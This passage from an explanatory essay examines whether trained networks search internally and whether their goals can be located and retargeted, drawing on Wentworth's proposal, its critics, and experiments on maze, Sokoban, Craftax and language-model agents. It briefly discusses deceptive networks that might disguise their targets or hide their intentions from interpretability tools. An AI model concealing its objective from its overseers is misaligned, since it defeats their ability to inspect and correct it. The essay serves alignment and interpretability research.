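Claude therefore has a goal word that shapes the line leading up to it, which is a plan and a form of look-ahead. Only the Claude study found several candidate words, and it didn't test whether a candidate's strength depends on how good a line it could end.

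The carrot couplet could provide such a test. Claude reached "rabbit" through a comparison, so an experimenter could tell it in advance not to use comparisons, without mentioning "rabbit" or "habit". If "rabbit" became weaker and "habit" stronger at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, that would suggest the model takes into account how it could reach each word. If their strengths stayed the same and only the finished line changed, the two candidates would look more like a list of associations.

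## Finding and changing the goal of a search

Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude changed how one line of verse ended. A more ambitious idea is to change the goal of a network's entire search. Wentworth (2022) calls this "retargeting the search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and it accounts for much of the interest in whether networks search at all.

The route-tracing program for the five-room maze takes its target, the exit, as an input. If we change the target from E to C, the program traces the routes to C, and its first move from S changes from A to B. The table of moves has no separate target, so someone would have to rewrite its entries to make it lead to C. If a trained network resembles the route-tracer, an experimenter with good enough tools could read its target and replace it.

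### What retargeting requires

Wentworth describes three steps: find the network's internal concept for what it should aim at, find its search process, and point the search at the concept. This would solve inner alignment, the problem of making a network's own objective match the intended one. The agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors is an example of inner alignment failing. These steps would not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective.

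The proposal depends on the network having a general search procedure that works for many targets. Wentworth expects networks to have one because a good search calls itself on smaller problems. To reach its final target, for example, it may first search for a way to reach an intermediate one, so it has to accept different targets.

The target also has to be separate from the search procedure, so that an experimenter can overwrite it without damaging anything else. Wentworth treats this separation as part of what "general-purpose" means, but training could instead build one fixed target into every step of a search.

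Finally, the network must have a concept of what we want, and we must be able to find it. Here Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that different minds learning about the same world arrive at similar concepts. He guesses that a concept of what the user intends would be easier to find than one of human values. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that such concepts may exist but be very fuzzy.

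Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He adds that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. That is not very reassuring if Demski is right that a powerful controller could do harm without any internal search.

### Swapping the target may not be enough

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that the systems we care about will work this way, because a network that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good plans. Suppose a network's habits produce ten routes that all lead to the exit. A new target changes which of the ten it picks, but perhaps none of them goes near the new target.

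The search algorithm A* has a similar problem. It explores positions in order of g + h, where g is the cost of reaching a position and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If an experimenter changes the target but not h, A* will explore the wrong positions first. Rohin Shah expects h to be highly specialised in capable systems.

Wentworth replies that a network could compute h for any target by solving an easier version of the problem. If we ignore a maze's walls, the distance from (x, y) to a target at (a, b) is

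√((x − a)² + (y − b)²).

For a walker at (1, 1), moving the target from (4, 5) to (1, 3) changes the estimate from 5 to 2, and the network doesn't have to learn anything new.

Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, whose evaluation rules and tables of solved endgames are built for winning and would be of little use if its goal were changed to maximising its number of pawns. A retargeted AI might likewise pursue its new goal so inefficiently that it loses to unmodified rivals. Defenders of the proposal answer that an AI specialised for one task wouldn't be the general kind they worry about, and that pursuing the right goal inefficiently may be good enough if competition is mild.

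Rohin Shah eventually accepted that a network could have a general search routine that calls itself, and whose outermost call sets the overall target. He saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a network, but still expected search to play only a minor role in practice.

### Moving the cheese

The closest experiment used a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a version with 3.5 million weights, which other researchers had trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

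Whether the mouse reaches the cheese is partly predictable. A simple statistical model based on three distances was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it does. One of the three is the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length. A program that compared routes would have no obvious reason to depend on straight-line distance.

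The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them track the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information that affects the choice.

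Next, they set just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that depth to a high value, at a location of their choice. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With those probabilities at each step, a mouse would finish a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, though it could recover from some mistakes. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

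Each steering vector worked in only one direction. Subtracting a "cheese" vector made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right corner" vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. If the network stored the strength of each goal as a single number, one would expect both adding and subtracting to work.

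These experiments show that the network's goal can be moved, but not that the network uses search to reach it. A thermostat also has an adjustable target, and it does no search. The network may just favour corridors that lead towards the location marked in its cheese channels. The mazes contain no loops, so the network never has to compare two direct routes to the same square.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the Sokoban studies, told AXRP in 2025 that a different network, which his team had trained on mazes, solved them by filling in dead ends. It blocked off every square with walls on three sides, and repeated this until only the path from the agent to the goal remained. A procedure like this could work with a new goal without evaluating any alternatives.

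The Sokoban agent provides much better evidence of search, but researchers have changed its plan, not its goal. The best evidence for search and the best evidence for a goal that can be changed therefore come from different networks.

### Looking for the objective directly

Some researchers have tried to find a network's objective without first working out how it chooses actions. One of them trained a small agent on reward A until it knew its environment well, then continued training it on an unrelated reward B. If only the goal had to change, the difference between the old weights θ_A and the new weights θ_B should show where the goal is stored. The researcher also tried reversing the change by using the weights

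θ_A − (θ_B − θ_A),

in the hope of producing an agent that avoids B. Even after some retraining to repair the damage, the agent showed no such tendency. The researcher concluded that training on B had also changed the agent's habits and knowledge, and that reversing a change in the weights need not reverse the goal.

Another team tried to see the states that a network considers while planning. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from an early layer's activations, then applied it to later layers. They first tested it on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their network only had to count the living cells after a few steps, but the decoded grids matched the real intermediate grids fairly well, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. In a chess network, the decoder mostly showed the current position with a few pieces added or missing, seemingly at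 random. The team suspected that networks plan in more abstract terms than complete board positions, which would be another case of the problem of disguised candidates.

*High-Level Interpretability* (2023) defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent uses to select actions that lead to its target. The researchers trained probes on maze networks from the same family as Mini and colleagues'. In a network that seeks cheese, probes on the middle and later layers located the cheese more accurately than probes on an untrained network did. They located a red gem, which was irrelevant to the task, only about as accurately as probes on the untrained network. However, the probes also found the mouse's own position, which the network needs but isn't its goal. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish an objective from other information used to choose an action.

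It might help to train an agent so that its goal has to be easy to change. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) describes an agent whose training alternated between rewarding blue keys and purple keys. The agent soon did well on both, and after each switch it adapted much faster than it had first learned. This suggests that the agent uses mostly the same machinery for both tasks, but the researcher had not yet located the part that differs.

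### Reflexes for particular goals

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent* (2025) directly attempted retargeting on a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Many tasks in the game have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

Linear probes could predict what the agent would gather or craft next, but no better than probes on the raw observation. Steering with the probes' vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

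Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy's performance. Combining two sets of weights usually made the agent pursue both goals.

But retraining had already found the right changes, and each set of weights worked for one goal. The researcher found no common set that could be pointed at an arbitrary target, and thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and doesn't plan far ahead. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how often the proposal's assumptions hold than of whether retargeting works when they do.

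### One number for each plan

In a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso suggested that a network may store candidate plans together with evaluations of how good they are, and that probes might find the evaluations. He later said on AXRP that this would avoid having to decode an intelligent network's picture of the future. The activations should contain a number for each outcome, and the network should act on the best one. An experimenter who found these numbers could watch for unusually high values, or set the numbers to zero to block long-term goals.

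By the time of the interview, he had doubts, because an AI that hides its intentions might need only a short chain of reasoning and no explicit comparison of futures. Filan also pointed out that a network could score actions in this way for a trivial short-term goal.

The later analysis of the Sokoban network found competing routes but no separate number for each complete plan, so it supports only part of this hypothesis. A researcher who looked only for such numbers could have missed the search.

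### Goals, subgoals and distractions

If a search calls itself on smaller problems, the same mechanism handles its overall goal and its subgoals. An experimenter might therefore mistake the current subgoal for the overall goal. Replacing that subgoal might achieve little, because the rest of the system could plan around the change. Wentworth proposes replacing only the goal of the outermost call, but the experimenter would still have to identify that call.

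In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and three quarters of those went towards the key.

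A real subgoal should stop attracting the agent once it is no longer useful. By this test, the key was mainly a subgoal, but it still attracted the agent somewhat when it was no longer useful. The prompt explained what keys were for, which may have suggested that this one mattered. Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode the goal's approximate location and several planned moves from the activations, but such probes cannot distinguish a goal from a subgoal or a distraction.

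A more basic objection is that a learned search may have no single objective. It could rule out some options by one standard and rank the rest by another. The maze network's behavior is consistent with this, since it heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Garriga-Alonso also expects trained networks to combine several drives, though he thinks Sokoban selects strongly for the one goal of solving the level.

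One reply is that an AI capable of long-term deception would need an explicit goal to plan with. Sceptics answer that people are very capable without any obvious place in the brain that holds a single goal. Wentworth, however, infers that people must have some search process that accepts new targets, because they can work out how to do almost any task an employer gives them. Both observations seem right, but a new task doesn't replace whatever made the person accept it, and retargeting an AI would have to change the equivalent in the AI too.

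Reading a target could be useful even if nobody can replace it. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that developers who find a bad target could restart training with different settings and check again. A deceptive network might disguise its target, so another commenter proposes running the tools from the start of training, before the network can hide anything.
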